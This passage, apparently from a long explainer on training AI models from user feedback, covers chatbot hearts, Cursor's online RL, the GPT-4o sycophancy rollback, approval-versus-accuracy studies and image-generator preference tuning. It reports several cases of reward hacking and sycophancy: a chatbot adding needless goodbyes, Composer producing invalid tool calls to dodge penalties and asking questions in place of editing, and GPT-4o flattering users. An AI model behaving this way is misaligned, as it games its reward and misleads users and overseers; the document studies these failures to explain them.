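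They then trained three policies from a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, the policy generated four responses, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely, with a KL penalty to limit drift. The policies differed only in the weight they gave to hearts. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, using reward models trained on data from paid annotators.

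| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness reward | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each policy answered at least a million live prompts. Per million prompts, the 28% gain means about 1,280 hearts, compared with 1,000 for the baseline. The 9.7% gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%.

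Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little for a reward with no natural zero. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a better idea of their size. It predicts that annotators will choose the better of two responses about 56% of the time when they differ by 0.25 in helpfulness, the gap between the baseline and the aggressive policy, and 52% of the time when they differ by 0.07, the gap for the moderate policy. So the moderate policy lost very little helpfulness, while the aggressive one lost enough for a careful reader to notice sometimes. Safety got slightly worse under both policies. One reason is that users rarely add a heart to a refusal, even a justified one, so the reward model for hearts sometimes scored proper refusals too low.

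The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The aggressive policy also learned to say goodbye for no reason, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!". In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often add one at the end of a pleasant conversation. The reward model learned this association, and the policy then produced more goodbyes. In one conversation, the user typed gibberish several times and the chatbot said goodbye each time. Both policies trained on hearts also ended about half as many responses with a follow-up question as the baseline did.

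This reward hacking appeared despite the KL penalty and the separate reward for helpfulness. The researchers mainly responded by trying several weights and avoiding the highest. They suggest it might work better to give a response credit for hearts only if its helpfulness score is already high. A goodbye would then earn credit when the user was leaving, but not in reply to a greeting.

### Accepted suggestions in Cursor Tab

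Cursor is a code editor with a model, Tab, that predicts what a programmer will do next. If the model is confident enough, it shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. At that rate, it takes about six hours to handle 100 million requests, the number of messages implied by Meta's training set, although not every request leads to a suggestion.

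A wrong suggestion interrupts the programmer, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. An earlier version of GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, used a small, separate statistical model to filter suggestions. It scored each one from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot hid any that scored below 15%. Cursor's developers preferred to change the Tab model itself, using rewards.

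Suppose they want a suggestion to appear only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. They give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, so showing it is better than showing nothing, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The same method works for any threshold t, with a reward of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

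No part of the system has to calculate p explicitly. Training uses a policy gradient, a method that makes an action more likely if it earned a positive reward and less likely if it earned a negative one. The direction in which to change the model's parameters is

average of [R × gradient of log π(a | s)]

where s is the state of the programmer's code, a is the action the model took (a particular suggestion, or none), π(a | s) is the probability it gave to that action, and R is the reward. The formula holds only for on-policy data, so after each update Cursor sends the new version to users and collects fresh responses. When Jackson and colleagues wrote, each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

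The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, then in the same amount of work they would accept about 30 of the new model's 79 suggestions and reject 49 instead of 70. The main improvement was fewer interruptions, which the reward was designed to achieve.

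If the model shows nothing, nobody finds out whether the programmer would have accepted a suggestion, so this feedback gives no direct evidence that a model has become too cautious. The policy therefore needs some randomness, so that it occasionally shows doubtful suggestions.

### From accepted code to code that stays

Trivial suggestions are also easily accepted. A programmer will nearly always accept a missing bracket, but it saves only one keystroke. According to *The road to better completions*, GitHub originally trained Copilot to maximise its acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple completions. It now also counts accepted-and-retained characters, the amount of suggested text still present in the final code. A newer model raised that measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. Counting retained characters also led an early version of the reinforcement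 learning to favour long completions and fill them with unnecessary comments, until GitHub added a penalty for those.

Cursor also looks at whether edits stay in users' code when it trains Composer, a coding agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current checkpoint (a saved version of the model), converts users' reactions into rewards, and updates the model. It then tests whether anything has got worse and releases the new checkpoint if it passes. In an A/B test, edits by Composer 1.5 persisted in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often. Delays also fell by 10.3%, which may by itself have improved users' mood.

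These are small gains. If one request in ten had led to a complaint, a relative fall of 3.13% would prevent about three complaints per thousand requests. Jackson and colleagues give no baseline rates or margins of error, so it's hard to say how much difference a programmer would notice. But a product with this much traffic can repeat the cycle several times a day, so small gains could add up.

Composer learned two ways to get a higher reward without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the instructions the agent sends to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example couldn't earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

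In the second case, Composer began to ask questions instead of editing. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so a risky edit could lower its reward, while asking the user to clarify the request could not, and nothing in the reward discouraged asking too much. The problem was harder to spot than a broken tool call because asking is right when a request is ambiguous. The developers noticed the falling rate of edits in their monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise it.

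Jackson and colleagues argue that training on live use makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to hide, because real users are trying to get something done and will object. This is convincing for a hack that annoys users within minutes, such as an agent that keeps asking questions, but less so for one they enjoy.

### Liking an answer and benefiting from it

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

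OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early view of why the update made the model sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company gave this explanation after the event, without an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs data contributed.

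The evidence about the release decision is clearer. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went with the users' approval, which was itself part of the problem.

*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, tests more directly whether ratings follow results. In the study, 297 people wrote two professional briefs, one about a four-day working week and one about hybrid work, with help from GPT-5.3. For the first brief, about half used an ordinary chat panel beside a document. The others had the same model and document, but after their first request they also had to fill in planning panels. They described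 the reader and the brief's purpose in one panel, then chose among options for its analysis and structure in the next.

A language model, calibrated on human ratings, then scored the briefs from 1 to 4 on each of seven criteria. The planners' briefs scored 0.089 points higher on average, a small but statistically reliable difference. Human raters read 107 of the briefs and scored the planners' 0.44 points higher. Yet the planners rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale, felt less in control and found the work more demanding. They still wrote slightly better briefs on the second task, when nobody had the panels.

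A developer who optimised this product for helpfulness ratings would have had reason to remove the panels that improved the writing. But the low ratings may have been reasonable. The planners spent an average of 28 minutes on the first brief and the others 16, and someone who values their time might rate an assistant as less helpful if it takes that much longer to produce a slightly better document. Because the experiment changed the interface and not the model, it shows that approval and quality can move in opposite directions, but not how often they do so across a chatbot's answers. Kewenig and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance, and the scoring model's ratings agreed only moderately with those of the human raters.

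In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used different instructions to create four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one that put accuracy before agreement, two that were sycophantic to different degrees, and a default with no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accurate version was right 82% of the time, the default 60%, and the most sycophantic 9%. About 400 people then each used one version, either to discuss political questions or to get feedback on emails they had written. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others.

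This supports the worry that training on approval would make a model less accurate, with two qualifications. First, people didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the default, so in this experiment they penalized disagreement but didn't clearly reward extra flattery. Naveed and Fain's default version already agreed with users' stated opinions 72% of the time on one benchmark, which may have left little approval to gain from agreeing more. Second, the accurate version didn't detectably improve the final emails, so the people who disliked it weren't turning down better results on that task.

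### How developers try to limit the damage

Developers rarely train on approval alone. Meta also rewarded its policies for helpfulness and safety, and OpenAI used thumbs data as one signal among many. Combining rewards helps if the other rewards are strong enough to penalise responses that win approval but shouldn't. However, a harmless approval signal can become harmful, even at the same weight, when an unrelated change weakens the other rewards. This seems to be what went wrong with the GPT-4o update.

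Another remedy is to measure something later and harder to fake than an immediate reaction. For code, retained characters and surviving edits do this. For chat, the usual measure is retention, or whether people come back. Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. If the share of a new user's first-day messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user would still be active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are only correlations, and a person who already enjoys the chatbot may both add more hearts and return more often. Retention also has the same weakness as approval, since people may keep coming back to an assistant that flatters them. It is also difficult to train on, because such long-term signals are much harder to predict from a single response, as Han and colleagues found.

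The last defence is to check a model before release. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a release over a model's behaviour even if A/B tests look good. Han and colleagues recommend rejecting any version that would get fewer hearts, but only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety. Composer's checkpoints also have to pass automatic tests, but a five-hour cycle leaves little time for people to try each one at length. That matters because only human testers noticed anything wrong with the GPT-4o update before its release.

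### Who responds, and what users know

Even sincere feedback comes from an uneven sample of users and tasks. Meta found that hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so the chatbot learned mostly from those conversations and less from requests for things like spreadsheet formulas. The design of the feedback tool also affects who responds. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between eBay and academic researchers, examined 40 popular generative AI products and found feedback tools in 32. These tools almost always invited negative feedback, but they invited positive feedback much less often or asked for less detail about it.

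The researchers also watched 13 eBay users, aged 36 to 70, try a prototype feedback tool. The participants disagreed about whether a thumbs up or down rated the latest output or the whole feature. When the researchers described a problem that seemed serious or technical, such as harmful content, some participants skipped the thumbs and looked for a way to report it or contact customer support. If people generally do this, thumbs data will contain many complaints about dull or irrelevant answers and too few about dangerous ones. The sample is too small and narrow to show how common this is.

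Most of the tools didn't explain what would happen to the feedback or who would see it. Some sent the vote to the company before showing a privacy notice. Most participants expected a thumbs-down to include the AI's output and the interaction that led to it, but only two mentioned that other data, such as location or purchase history, might be sent too. Participants weren't especially worried, and some liked the idea of attaching their user ID because eBay could then contact them about the problem. Frik and colleagues found that reading the privacy notice did little to change people's attitude to giving feedback.

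People who never click thumbs up or down may still supply training data. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined the policies of six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, and found that all six used people's chats for training by default. Most, but not all, let users opt out.

Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, for the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to review real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the person seems to want, and then rates and criticises several possible responses. This combines real users' prompts with paid labellers' judgements. One aim is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, which users' own ratings might not achieve.

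The contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT has remembered about the user, which can include where the person lives. Some of the prompts asked the chatbot to keep their contents private. OpenAI told 404 Media that it first passes conversations through a model called Privacy Filter, which is meant to remove personal information, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that they didn't think ChatGPT's users knew about the review. In Europe, a 2025 ruling by the EU's top court makes the company that collects the data responsible for informing users. Constantin (2026) connects this ruling to OpenAI's use of contractors in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*.

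## How do image generators collect and use preferences?

Image generators can collect preferences during ordinary use, as Cursor does when users accept its suggestions. A person types a prompt, the product shows several images, and the person picks one to keep or enlarge. Unlike a heart given to a chatbot's only answer, this choice also shows which images the person turned down.

### What people see at a glance

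Most people can take in four small images in a few seconds, while comparing two long answers can take minutes. People also don't need training to have an opinion about an image's colour, composition or mood. In *Finding the subjective truth*, Rapidata, a company that sells human feedback, describes showing people pairs of images inside mobile apps, at most three tasks at a time. It reports collecting more than two million votes this way in a few days.

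Other qualities take longer to check. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists common faults such as the wrong number of objects and distorted or duplicated limbs. A hand with six fingers or a misspelt word on a shop sign is easy to miss in a thumbnail, and a person who doesn't reread the prompt may forget that it asked for five birds.

Rapidata's ranking of image models changed with the question it asked. It asked people which of two images they preferred, which looked more plausible, and which better matched the caption. Stable Diffusion, an openly available image model, came last of four on preference but beat DALL-E 3 and Midjourney on plausibility. One of its plausible images did not follow its prompt, "A sign that says 'Diffusion'". For the caption question, Rapidata reveals the prompt one word at a time and makes people confirm they have read it before they can choose.

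Even careful judges disagree about pictures. Xu and colleagues' trained annotators agreed with one another on 65.3% of pairs, which gives about 0.23 bits per label by the earlier formula for noisy labels. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) asked friends and colleagues to predict which image the writer of a prompt had chosen. These judges could see the prompt but didn't know what picture its writer had in mind, and they scored 68.0%. Random guessing would score 56.8%, because a tie can earn half a point, so they closed only about a quarter of the gap between chance and a perfect score.

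### One choice from a grid of four

When a person picks image A from a grid of A, B, C and D, the choice gives three pairwise labels (A beats B, A beats C and A beats D) but no information about the order of B, C and D. The click has four possible outcomes, so it carries at most log₂(4) = 2 bits, compared with 4.6 bits for a full ranking.

The Bradley–Terry model extends naturally to a choice among four:

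P(A chosen) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C) + e^r(D))

If a reward model scores all four images equally, the probability of choosing image A is 1/4. Treating the click as three independent comparisons instead gives the same outcome a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, so the training loss for that click is three bits rather than two. Splitting grids into pairs therefore makes a data set look larger than it is, as happened with InstructGPT's rankings.

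Bigger grids offer more information per click. Midjourney's draft mode makes 24 images at once, according to Releasebot's *Midjourney Release Notes* (2026). One pick from 24 yields 23 preference pairs and, if the person looked at all 24 images, up to 4.6 bits of information. A full ranking of four images has the same limit, because four images can be ordered in 24 ways.

Kirstain and colleagues tried three formats in their web app: four images, two images, and two images with the option of a tie. The third was best for both engagement and agreement between raters. When a person rejects an image, the app replaces it and keeps the winner on screen, so each comparison after the first requires looking at only one new image. Each comparison has three possible answers, so it gives up to 1.6 bits per new image, compared with half a bit per image for picking one from a grid of four.

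### Who judged the public data sets

Researchers outside the big companies mostly work with a few shared collections. Kirstain and colleagues recruited people through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and collected the choices they made while using the app for their own purposes. Xu and colleagues hired annotators through a data company. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) built the HPDv3 data set from paid annotations and Midjourney users' picks.

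| Collection | Who judged | What they judged | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 4,375 users of a web app | Two images made from their own prompt | 583,747 training comparisons |
| ImageReward | Trained annotators | Four to nine images made from somebody else's prompt | 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts |
| HPDv3 | 9 to 19 annotators per pair, plus Midjourney users | Two images, or a grid of four | 1.17 million comparisons |
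| Rapidata | 144,292 people in 145 countries | Two images, with one of three questions | Over 2 million votes on 282 prompts |

The Pick-a-Pic figures describe the version used in the original experiments. A later release has 851,293 pairs across 58,960 prompts, according to *FestDPO* (2026). Pick-a-Pic's users knew what they wanted but had no instructions to follow. Kirstain and colleagues banned users who judged implausibly fast and capped each person's contributions, initially at 1,000.

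ImageReward's annotators, by contrast, followed written criteria and rated each image for its match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking the set. Inspectors checked every annotation. The work took two months, so judging images isn't always quick.

The reward models trained on the two collections are each better at predicting the choices of the people who supplied their training data. PickScore, which Kirstain and colleagues trained on their users' choices, is 9.4 percentage points more accurate than ImageReward at predicting those users' choices, but 3.5 points less accurate at predicting those of ImageReward's annotators.

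Ma and colleagues required annotators to pass a test against the judgements of 20 professional artists before starting. They report average agreement of 76.5%, up from 59.9% in the previous version of their data set, and attribute the increase to better annotation. The pairs may also have been easier to judge, since the new version adds high-quality photographs and images from much better models. For training, they kept only pairs on which annotators agreed with more than 95% confidence. This removes careless labels but also pairs on which people's tastes differ, so the reward model learns mostly the preferences people share.

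Rapidata's two million votes are less useful as training data than the total suggests, because they cover only about 27,000 pairs of images, each judged 26 times on each of three questions. Repeated judgments suit the dataset's purpose, which was to rank four models reliably, but 282 prompts are very few for teaching a model what people want in general. Rapidata is also describing its own product, so its claim to reach a representative sample of the world needs an outside check.

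These reward models have improved more from better starting models than from more labels. Xu and colleagues raised accuracy from 63.1% to 65.1% by increasing the training set from 1,000 prompts to 8,000. With the same labels, Ma and colleagues gained 13.4 points on their own test by replacing CLIP, an older model that matches images to text, with a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model.

### What Midjourney has disclosed

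Midjourney, which runs one of the best-known commercial image generators, publishes little about its training. Its *AB2013 Documentation* (2026), a disclosure required by California law, lists "human-provided annotations, ratings, and preferences" among the company's training data, along with data that users provide by using the service. Midjourney doesn't say how many ratings it has or how it trains on them.

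Midjourney also asks its users for ratings directly, in events it calls rating parties. Buntworthy (2023), a user, was already inviting other subscribers to one for version 5 in March 2023. For version 8, Midjourney ran four rounds, each with a different purpose:

1. In Midjourney's *V8 Rating Party!*, users compared images that were deliberately plain or even bad. The company described labelling "junk" as an important part of the process.
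2. In Midjourney's *V8 Rating Party! (Round 2)*, the prompts asked for text in the image, and the company hoped to improve typography with one day of ratings.
3. The third-round notice, Midjourney's *V8 Rating Party*, announced a move from learning what is bad to learning what is good.
4. For the final round, under the same title, Midjourney's *V8 Rating Party* promised pairs in strongly different styles, to calibrate personalisation.

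In every round, users saw two images and either chose the one they found more beautiful or skipped the pair. The round about text used the same instruction, so a user could follow it and still choose an attractive sign with a spelling mistake over a plain one spelled correctly. The ratings continued after release, and Midjourney said in *V8.1 Updates* that they were helping it improve quality for version 8.2.

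Midjourney may also learn from ordinary clicks, but this is less clear. Jim Fan, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2023), suggested that Midjourney was using upscales, the clicks that enlarge one image from a grid, as a reward signal for RLHF, but he called this a guess. The 2026 disclosure confirms training on preferences but doesn't mention upscales.

Ma and colleagues collected 331,955 images from Midjourney's Discord server, with a record of which ones users selected. If all of these came in complete grids of four, they represent about 83,000 choices, or 249,000 pairs of a selected and an unselected image. Selecting an image may not always indicate a preference, because a user might enlarge it to inspect a flaw.

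### From a label to a diffusion model

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps, guided by the prompt. To train the model, developers add noise to real images and have it predict the noise they added.

This process complicates preference tuning. A language model assigns a probability to each token, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole response, which both PPO and DPO need. With a diffusion model, the probability of an image is hard to compute because many paths through the noise could lead to the same image. The methods below work around this problem.

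### ReFL sends the reward backwards through the image

Xu and colleagues' method, Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL), uses the fact that a reward model is a neural network. Calculus can show how each pixel should change to raise its score, and then how the generator's parameters should change to produce those pixels. In their experiments, the generator removed noise in 40 steps, and one round of training went as follows:

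1. Update the generator on an ordinary pair of text and image, with its original training loss, so that it doesn't forget how to make images.
2. Take a prompt and some random noise, and choose a stopping point at random among the last ten steps.
3. Run the generator up to that point without recording the calculations, then run one more step and record it.
4. Predict the finished image directly from there, and score it with the reward model.
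5. Work backwards from the score, through the image and the recorded step, to the generator's parameters, and adjust them to raise the score.

The loss for the last step is

loss = λ · φ(r(prompt, image))

where φ turns a high reward into a low loss and λ, which was 0.001, sets how strongly the reward counts.

Xu and colleagues chose the steps by scoring predicted images at every stage. All the images scored badly before step 15, and good images became clearly distinguishable from bad ones after step 30. Training on the last step alone was unstable, so they varied the stopping point.

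People preferred the tuned model's images to those of the original, Stable Diffusion 1.4, in 58.8% of comparisons on 466 prompts from real users. RAFT, a rival method that repeatedly fine-tunes a generator on its own highest-scoring images, won 49.9% of comparisons after one round, 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three. All the methods used the same reward model, trained on people's choices, so RAFT's decline shows how quickly a generator can overfit to such a model.

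### DDPO treats each denoising step as a decision

Denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), which Kevin Black and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the policy gradient used by Cursor Tab. Each denoising step counts as an action. The policy sees the noisy image x_t and the prompt c, and chooses a slightly cleaner image x_(t−1). The reward arrives only at the end, when the reward model scores the finished image x₀. The direction in which to change the parameters is

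average of [r(x₀, c) × sum over steps of gradient of log π(x_(t−1) | x_t, c)]

The probability of a whole image is hard to compute, but the probability of one step is easy. At each step, the model predicts where the cleaner image should lie and the sampler adds a little randomness around that prediction. The log-probability of the result is, apart from a constant,

−(distance between the result and the prediction)² / (2 × variance of the added randomness)

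Making a step more likely therefore means moving the prediction towards what the sampler happened to produce. In practice, developers first subtract the average reward from each image's reward, so that the steps that produced an above-average image become more likely and those that produced a below-average one become less likely.

Suppose an image of a cat scores well because of its eyes, which took shape in the last few steps. DDPO makes all the steps more likely, including those that laid out the dull background, and the error averages out over many other images. It needs more images than ReFL because it uses only a score for the whole image, which doesn't show which pixels made it good. But it doesn't need the reward's gradient, so the reward can be a neural network, a program that counts objects, or a person's rating.

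### Diffusion-DPO learns from the pairs directly

Diffusion-DPO, from Bram Wallace and colleagues, adapts DPO so that developers can train on a collection such as Pick-a-Pic without a reward model. In place of an image's probability, it uses how accurately the model predicts the noise added to that image. Roughly speaking, a more accurate prediction means the model assigns the image a higher probability.

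For each labelled pair, training adds a known amount of noise to both images. The policy and a frozen copy of the starting model each predict that noise. Write e(image) for the squared error of a prediction. The loss is

loss = −log σ(−B · [(e_policy(chosen) − e_ref(chosen)) − (e_policy(rejected) − e_ref(rejected))])

B combines β from ordinary DPO with the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. When training starts, the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose the policy's error on the chosen image falls from 1.00 to 0.98, while its error on the rejected image rises from 1.00 to 1.01. The bracket is now −0.03, and if B is 50, the loss becomes −log σ(1.5), or about 0.20.

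A weakness of the formula is that it depends only on the difference between the errors. If the error rises to 1.02 on the chosen image and 1.05 on the rejected one, the bracket is still −0.03 and the loss is still 0.20, even though the policy now models both images worse.

The method is offline in its basic form. Pick-a-Pic's images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, so a newer generator trained on that dataset learns from choices between images it would rarely produce. On Ma and colleagues' benchmark, images from Stable Diffusion XL score 8.2 on average, and images from the newer Flux-dev score 10.4.

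### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Much recent work replaces DDPO's average reward with a comparison within a small group of images. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the generator makes several images for one prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. *Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists half a dozen versions of GRPO for image models from 2025 and 2026. *FestDPO* adapts DPO to generators that need only a few denoising steps.

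*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) questions the Bradley–Terry model's assumption that preferences fit on a single scale. People might prefer a photograph to a painting, the painting to a cartoon and the cartoon to the photograph, and no set of three scores can represent that. The paper instead looks for a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. It still uses the first version of Pick-a-Pic as training data.

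Other methods leave the generator unchanged and use more computation for each image. Kirstain and colleagues demonstrated the simplest version in 2023. They generated 100 images per prompt, varying the prompt's wording, and used PickScore to select one. People preferred the selected image to an ordinary single image 71.4% of the time.

Ma and colleagues' Chain-of-Human-Preference first runs several generators on the prompt and keeps the one with the highest average score from their HPSv3 reward model. That generator then makes a batch of images, the reward model picks the best, and the generator adds noise to it and generates again from the noisy image. The score rose from 11.34 after the first round of choosing a generator to 12.84 after four rounds of refining images.

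A rising score is weak evidence of improvement when the model that gives the score also chooses the images, so they also asked people. In a study of 100 images, people preferred the results chosen with HPSv3 to those chosen with ImageReward 87% of the time. This shows that HPSv3 works better for this procedure, but not how much the procedure improves on a single image from a good generator.

### Learning one person's taste from a few ratings

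All of these methods can learn a reward that averages over everyone who gave labels. Personalisation estimates a separate reward for each user, who may have rated only a few dozen images. The usual solution starts from what most people like and adjusts as evidence about the user builds up.

Take a single quality, vividness, and suppose that the average person chooses the more vivid of two images 73% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of 1 in the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose also that individual weights vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. A new user rates four pairs and picks the muted image in three. Taken alone, these ratings suggest that the user chooses vivid images 25% of the time. The best estimate of the weight, taking both the ratings and the crowd into account, maximises

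log σ(w) + 3 log σ(−w) − (w − 1)² / 2

The maximum is at w = 0, which corresponds to 50%. If the user then picks the muted image in 30 of 40 pairs, the estimate falls to about 30%. After 300 of 400 pairs, it is very close to 25%, and other people's preferences hardly affect it.

Bai and colleagues did this with 50 qualities at once. A vision-language model tagged 50,000 images with 512 attributes, such as art style and colour palette, and they compressed these attributes into 50 dimensions. An evaluator scores every image on each dimension. Each user has 50 weights, made up of a shared part and a personal deviation. The calculation penalises large deviations, so the weights of a user with few ratings stay close to the shared ones.

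In a test on 631 Pick-a-Pic users, with 50 comparisons held out from each, the method predicted 77.1% of the held-out choices correctly, compared with 69.5% for a version with the same weights for everyone. Personal weights improved accuracy by at least 5.5 points even for users with only 11 to 20 training comparisons. But most users had more than 60, so the average mainly describes people who had already made many comparisons.

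Pick-a-Pic's design may also inflate the result. Its app keeps the winning image on screen for the next comparison, so the same image can appear in both a training pair and a test pair. Some of the gain could come from the model having learned that a user liked one particular image. A stricter test would use only prompts that don't appear in the training data.

To make images with a user's weights, Bai and colleagues adjusted the random noise that Stable Diffusion 3.5 starts from, in 30 small steps, to raise the user's predicted reward. They did not change the generator itself. GPT-5.5 rated the results above the ordinary generator's images in 63.0% of comparisons, using a profile it had built from ten of the user's past choices. Four general measures of image quality showed no consistent improvement, which suggests that the gain came from matching individual taste, but the users themselves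 did not judge the images.

Midjourney has offered personalisation since June 2024. At first, users needed at least 200 ratings or likes to turn it on, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*. In December 2024, Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards* announced a faster system, in which a profile needed 40 ratings to start and should be fairly stable by 200. It would still improve noticeably at 2,000, but users "shouldn't practically need 10,000 anymore". Crosley's version 8 guide, *Midjourney V8 Prompting*, repeats the first three figures and adds that version 7 profiles carry over after a few more ratings.

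These are the company's own descriptions, and there is no published measure of what "stable" means. But they fit the example, in which early ratings change the estimate a lot and later ones refine it. In *Midjourney Personalization Flaws*, Gwern called the 2024 feature inefficient and noisy but still useful, and suggested choosing more carefully which images to ask about. Midjourney has since changed the interface instead, replacing one-on-one comparisons with a scrolling list of images to click. Its *Personalization and Web Updates* describes the new interface as faster, more accurate and less likely to make people anxious.

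### House style and lost variety

Most prompts leave many details unspecified. If somebody asks for "a bicycle", the generator has to supply the light, the angle and the colours. According to The Decoder, Midjourney's defaults generally reflect the combined preferences and biases of its community.

A small majority preference can make one style dominate a generator's output. Suppose a generator makes vivid and muted images equally often, and people choose the vivid one 60% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the vivid style has a reward advantage of log(0.6 / 0.4), about 0.41. The best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies the original odds by e^(0.41/β). With β at 0.1, vivid images become 58 times as likely as muted ones and make up 98% of the output. The 40% of people who prefer muted images would then almost never see one unless they asked. With β at 1, the output would match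 the 60–40 split in the labels.

Comparing images side by side may also favour some styles. In an essay on epistemic calibration, the blogger thesephist compares the problem to a wall of televisions in a shop, all set to their brightest and most saturated colours. People choose the brightest picture when they see it beside duller ones, though they might not want it at home.

Kirstain and colleagues used three models, each at three guidance settings, to generate images from captions of everyday photographs. Guidance controls how strongly a model follows the prompt, and higher guidance tends to make images more vivid. People ranked the nine sets of images, and the researchers also ranked them by FID, a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones as a group. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.90, so people tended to prefer the sets that were less like the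 photographs. The researchers suspect that vividness was the reason.

Reward models learn the same tendency. When PickScore and CLIP each chose the best of 100 images, a separate model of aesthetic appeal scored PickScore's choice higher for 68.5% of prompts. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore sometimes chose a more beautiful image over one that matched the prompt better. Ma and colleagues found that repeated refinement guided by PickScore produced oversaturated colours. Such a reward model may also score an image lower for being ugly, even if the prompt asked for ugliness.

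There is less direct evidence that preference tuning reduces variety. Gwern, in *Generative AI mode collapse*, blames it for "the Midjourney look", and the arithmetic above shows how that could happen. But a recognisable look could also come from the choice of training images or from high guidance, and outsiders can't compare Midjourney's models before and after tuning. Researchers could test this on an open model by generating a hundred images from the same prompt before tuning and a hundred after, at the same guidance setting, and measuring how much the images differ within each set.

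## Why does the effort of labelling limit how general a model's behaviour becomes?

A policy has to handle far more kinds of request than people ever judge. Most labels concern a short answer, a picture or a few lines of code, because these are easy to judge or because a user happened to react to one. If that narrowness ends up in the policy's behaviour, it should happen in four steps:

1. Long, unfamiliar or technical outputs take more time and skill to judge, so people judge fewer of them.
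2. Labels therefore gather on short, familiar, single-turn outputs, and come from the people most willing to give them.
3. A reward model trained on these labels makes more mistakes on everything else.
4. Training raises the reward model's score, so the policy inherits its mistakes.

This argument treats three different problems as one. A developer may have too few labels, labels on the wrong prompts and outputs, or judges who can't tell which output is better. Collecting more labels of the same kind solves the first problem, does little for the second, and makes matters worse if the judges are consistently wrong.

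### What people are asked to judge

Researchers often choose material that people can judge. Stiennon and colleagues kept only Reddit forums that the general public could understand and summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, but labelling still took thousands of hours. Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's labellers to skip prompts whose task was very unclear, so the reward model learned little about the requests people found hardest to interpret.

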